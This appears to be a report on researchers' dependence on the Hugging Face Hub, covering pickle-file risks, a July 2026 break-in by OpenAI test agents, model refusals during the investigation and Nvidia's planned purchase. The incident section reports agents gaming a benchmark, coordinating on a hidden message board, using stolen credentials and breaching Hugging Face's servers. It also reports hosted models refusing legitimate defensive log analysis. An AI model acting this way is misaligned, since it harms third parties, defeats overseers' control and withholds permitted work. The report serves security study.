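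By November the administration was discussing a much milder plan. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the plan would make American companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. The aim is to discourage companies from using the models, without imposing new restrictions. Treasury and White House officials have discussed the plan, but it isn't clear whether it has much support or would become a formal rule.

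Disclosure wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model, and it could help researchers, who rarely know which products run on the models they study. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service agent. If companies had to name the exact model and version, a researcher who discovered a backdoor in a model could warn the companies using it. Disclosing only that a company uses "Chinese AI" would help little. The plan would also leave out American open models, which can have the same faults.

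Even knowing the exact name of the model would give outside testers only a starting point. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, also uses Qwen, but a spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" it. Outsiders could test the public version of Qwen, but they would need access from Thomson Reuters to find out whether the retrained version has the same faults.

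## What follows from depending on one platform

Most researchers get their models, datasets and tests from the Hugging Face Hub. An intruder could alter those files, and new terms could make them expensive or impossible to get. A new owner could decide which models people find first. Researchers can cheaply protect themselves against some of these risks, but only if they act before something goes wrong.

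### Files that can run code

Anyone with an account can upload files to the Hub, including pickle files, which can run code on the computer that opens them. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to named functions. In a harmless file, the function assembles a table of weights, but the file's creator can name almost any function, including one that sends commands to the operating system. Python calls the function while loading the file, before the user runs the model.

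The safetensors format avoids this by storing no instructions. The file begins with a list of each table's name, shape, number format and position. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. Recent versions of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to run models, have also made pickle files less dangerous by blocking calls to functions outside an approved list by default.

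Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository may also contain Python code that the user must allow to run, or templates, which are pieces of text with blanks for software to fill in. A template can run commands if the software processes it unsafely. Safetensors also stores backdoored weights like any others, so a file that is safe to load can still contain an unsafe model.

Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and lists the functions that a pickle file would call, without running the file. This catches careless attackers, but a scanner and Python may process the same file differently. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on the Hub whose pickle files broke off just after a harmful instruction. The break caused an error in the scanner, which didn't flag the files, but Python would have carried out the instruction before reaching the break.

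A scan of the files also can't show who uploaded them. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that used OpenAI's name and became popular on the site before anyone discovered its malware. The article attributes the problem to the platforms' origins in academic publishing, where people valued easy sharing. It contrasts the platforms with app stores, which review what they offer.

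The deception can also fool a company's own staff. According to *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher registered an unverified account in a company's name, and employees mistook it for the official one and joined.

A researcher can avoid most of these dangers by following the link on the developer's own website, choosing safetensors files and refusing custom code. If a model needs custom code, it's safer to run it on a machine with no passwords or private data. Hugging Face can't be so selective, because its servers have to process the datasets that strangers upload, and AI models used that processing to break in in July 2026.

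### How OpenAI's models broke in

OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model trained to be unusually persistent. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server.

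Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. They found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on the software server. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

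OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up a message board and reached the internet |
| 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them |
| 11 | Agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, then run commands |
| 12 | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems and copied private benchmark files |
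| 13 | Agents altered a private code repository and proposed the change, which nobody accepted; Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved |
| 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents used the software server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Hugging Face therefore had to detect and stop the attack without help from OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out.

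### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers, and collected credentials for several internal services.

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or apps. The company had also checked its published software and found it clean. According to a later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also read some technical records of customers' searches.

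These findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruder lacked access to publish one. The evidence comes mainly from the two companies' own logs and investigations. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm it independently because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach.

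Researchers who recorded a model's SHA-256 hash before 9 July can check the file on the Hub without relying on anyone's logs. If the hash is still the same, nobody has altered the file. A hash taken from the site after the attack is weaker evidence, because it would match even if the file had already been altered.

The exposed user credentials are a more ordinary danger. The agents confirmed that the 14 sets they found allowed changes to files. Someone with one of these credentials could upload a new version of a model in its owner's name, and it would look like a routine update. Researchers who specify a commit identifier would not load the new version by accident, but they could still choose it because they trust the owner.

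### Test answers on a shared server

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how to get past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned that check on, so the agents could have submitted the flags they generated.

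This account is probably better than the earlier ones, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't read that much themselves, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught these copies making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

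The attack showed that keeping a dataset private depends on the security of the platform that stores it. The agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. They also took a smaller private archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five pieces to a public dataset. Benchmark developers who keep hidden answers on a shared server now have to consider that the models they test may try to find those answers.

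Better storage wouldn't have protected ExploitGym, though, because the agents could calculate the flags. They had correctly guessed that the test used its default seed, the starting value for generating the flags. A random seed for each run, held only by the scorer, would have prevented this trick. Removing the impossible tasks would also have given the agents less reason to cheat.

The same problem affects an outsider who writes 200 new dangerous requests to check a developer's refusal score. If they keep the requests in a private repository and a copy leaks into a model's training data, a high refusal rate for that model will mean little. It would be safer to keep the requests offline and publish only a hash of the file, so that others can later confirm the requests didn't change. With an open-weight model, the outsider can run the whole test on their own machine. To test a closed model,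 they have to send the requests to its developer, so the requests are unseen only the first time.

### The attack logs that hosted models wouldn't read

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents and first tried to analyse them with leading AI models, through their developers' services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the services' filters blocked many of the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face says "refused a large part of that work".

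Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines, so the credentials in the logs never left the company. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Willison considers the incident the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

Developers can remove this obstacle for people they trust, so one reply is that defenders can arrange access in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack. The METR and Redwood investigators also ran into OpenAI's filters, even while working at its offices, until the company gave them a version without the filters.

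That reply is correct but incomplete. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but membership of OpenAI's programme wouldn't have changed which requests Anthropic's models refused. A company can't predict which service it will need, and it has little time to apply for access while intruders are moving through its servers. Even approved users of a hosted model have to send their logs to another company.

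Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Both recommendations are sensible, although a model that will read any attack log may also help someone write an attack.

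### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and employees up to $1 billion in shares to encourage them to stay. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the timetable for the Hugging Face deal hasn't changed and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the upheaval hadn't derailed it.

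In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, work with every cloud service and type of chip, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's computing to build on the site. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks such commitments, found most of these promises in Nvidia's filing to the US financial regulator, but not the one about Nvidia's computing. A company has more to lose from a misleading statement to investors than from one in a blog post. Still, a declared intention in a filing isn't a contract with the site's users, and Huang didn't specify in the announcement how long the promises will last.

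### What the promises leave out

Huang doesn't mention search or ranking. Nvidia could accept every developer's models, support every chip and still show its own models first. It has a motive because it is, by Huang's account, the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Researchers often study whichever models are popular, so a change in ranking could gradually change which models get tested for safety.

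The announcement also doesn't cover storage prices or the rules for deleting files. It includes no promise that researchers will keep getting detailed download records like those Longpre and colleagues used. An owner could restrict those records without closing the platform to anyone.

Outsiders can prepare by saving the site's terms, prices and search results regularly until the sale is complete. If Nvidia's models rose in the rankings soon afterwards, outsiders could use the saved results to prove the change but not its cause, since the models might have become more popular. Inside the Suits suggests checking a year after completion whether models built for AMD or Intel chips still get equal treatment.

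The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that officials are asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment, and its inquiry doesn't mean it will oppose the deal. If regulators approved the sale on condition that Nvidia treat all models equally in search, that condition would protect researchers better than any voluntary promise because it would be enforceable.

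There is also a case for the sale. Nvidia can afford better security and more storage than Hugging Face can. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a commercial reason to keep people using the Hub. It has much less reason to support models designed to run on a competitor's chips.

Governments can restrict Hugging Face regardless of who owns it. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026) notes that Nvidia warned investors in its filing about possible government limits on open models. A ban on Chinese models, for example, could apply to Hugging Face even under its current owners.

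### Other places to keep and run models

No other service combines the Hub's size with guaranteed storage, so researchers who want to reduce their dependence on it have to combine several.

| Alternative | Cost to the researcher | How long the files last | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private copy | Storage | As long as the researcher keeps it | Others may have no right to receive it |
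| A public mirror | Free to use; the operator pays | As long as the operator pays | It may copy deletions and altered files |
| ModelScope | Free for public models | As long as its owner allows | Alibaba owns it |
| A research archive such as Zenodo | Free up to 50 gigabytes per deposit | Decades, if its plans hold | Large models don't fit in one deposit |
| Public computing | Free, but researchers have to apply | Usually until the project ends | It provides machines, not an archive |

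A mirror is a site that copies the contents of another. It keeps files available if the original site goes down, but a mirror that updates automatically will also copy a tampered model or delete a withdrawn one. For research, a mirror should keep the old versions and their hashes.

Storage for such a mirror needn't cost much. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues studied account for about half of the downloads they counted. If those models averaged 20 gigabytes, one copy of each would take up 57.5 terabytes and cost $690 a month at Hugging Face's price for extra public storage. Storing older versions and sending files to users would cost extra. Missing licences would also limit which models the mirror could share.

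Alibaba's ModelScope is the main Chinese counterpart to the Hub. It would be a useful second source if an American order affected Hugging Face. But Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, so researchers who moved there to avoid Nvidia's conflict of interest would face a similar one, on a platform under Chinese jurisdiction.

Research archives are the most permanent option. Zenodo, which the European physics laboratory CERN runs, gives each deposit a DOI and doesn't let depositors replace the files unnoticed. If Zenodo has to withdraw a deposit, it leaves a notice in its place. A 50-gigabyte deposit can hold a model with 25 billion weights at two bytes each, which covers most of the models in studies of emergent misalignment. A model with a trillion weights would need 40 such deposits.

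But an archive shouldn't promise to keep everything forever. Permanent copies of LAION's withdrawn image list, for example, would have kept links to child sexual abuse material in circulation. A public notice and hashes of the withdrawn files let later researchers identify what was removed without giving them access to it.

Archived weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give American researchers free time on public supercomputers and donated commercial services. Researchers can use such machines to repeat experiments on models too large for their university's computers, but they have to compete for time and store the results elsewhere.

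Switzerland has used public computing to build its own model, Apertus. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. Because the project doesn't depend on selling access to the model, its developers could publish far more about the training than most companies do. But Alps uses Nvidia chips, and the developers distribute Apertus through Hugging Face. If the sale goes through, even this publicly funded project will depend on Nvidia both for the chips that train its models and for the site where people download them.
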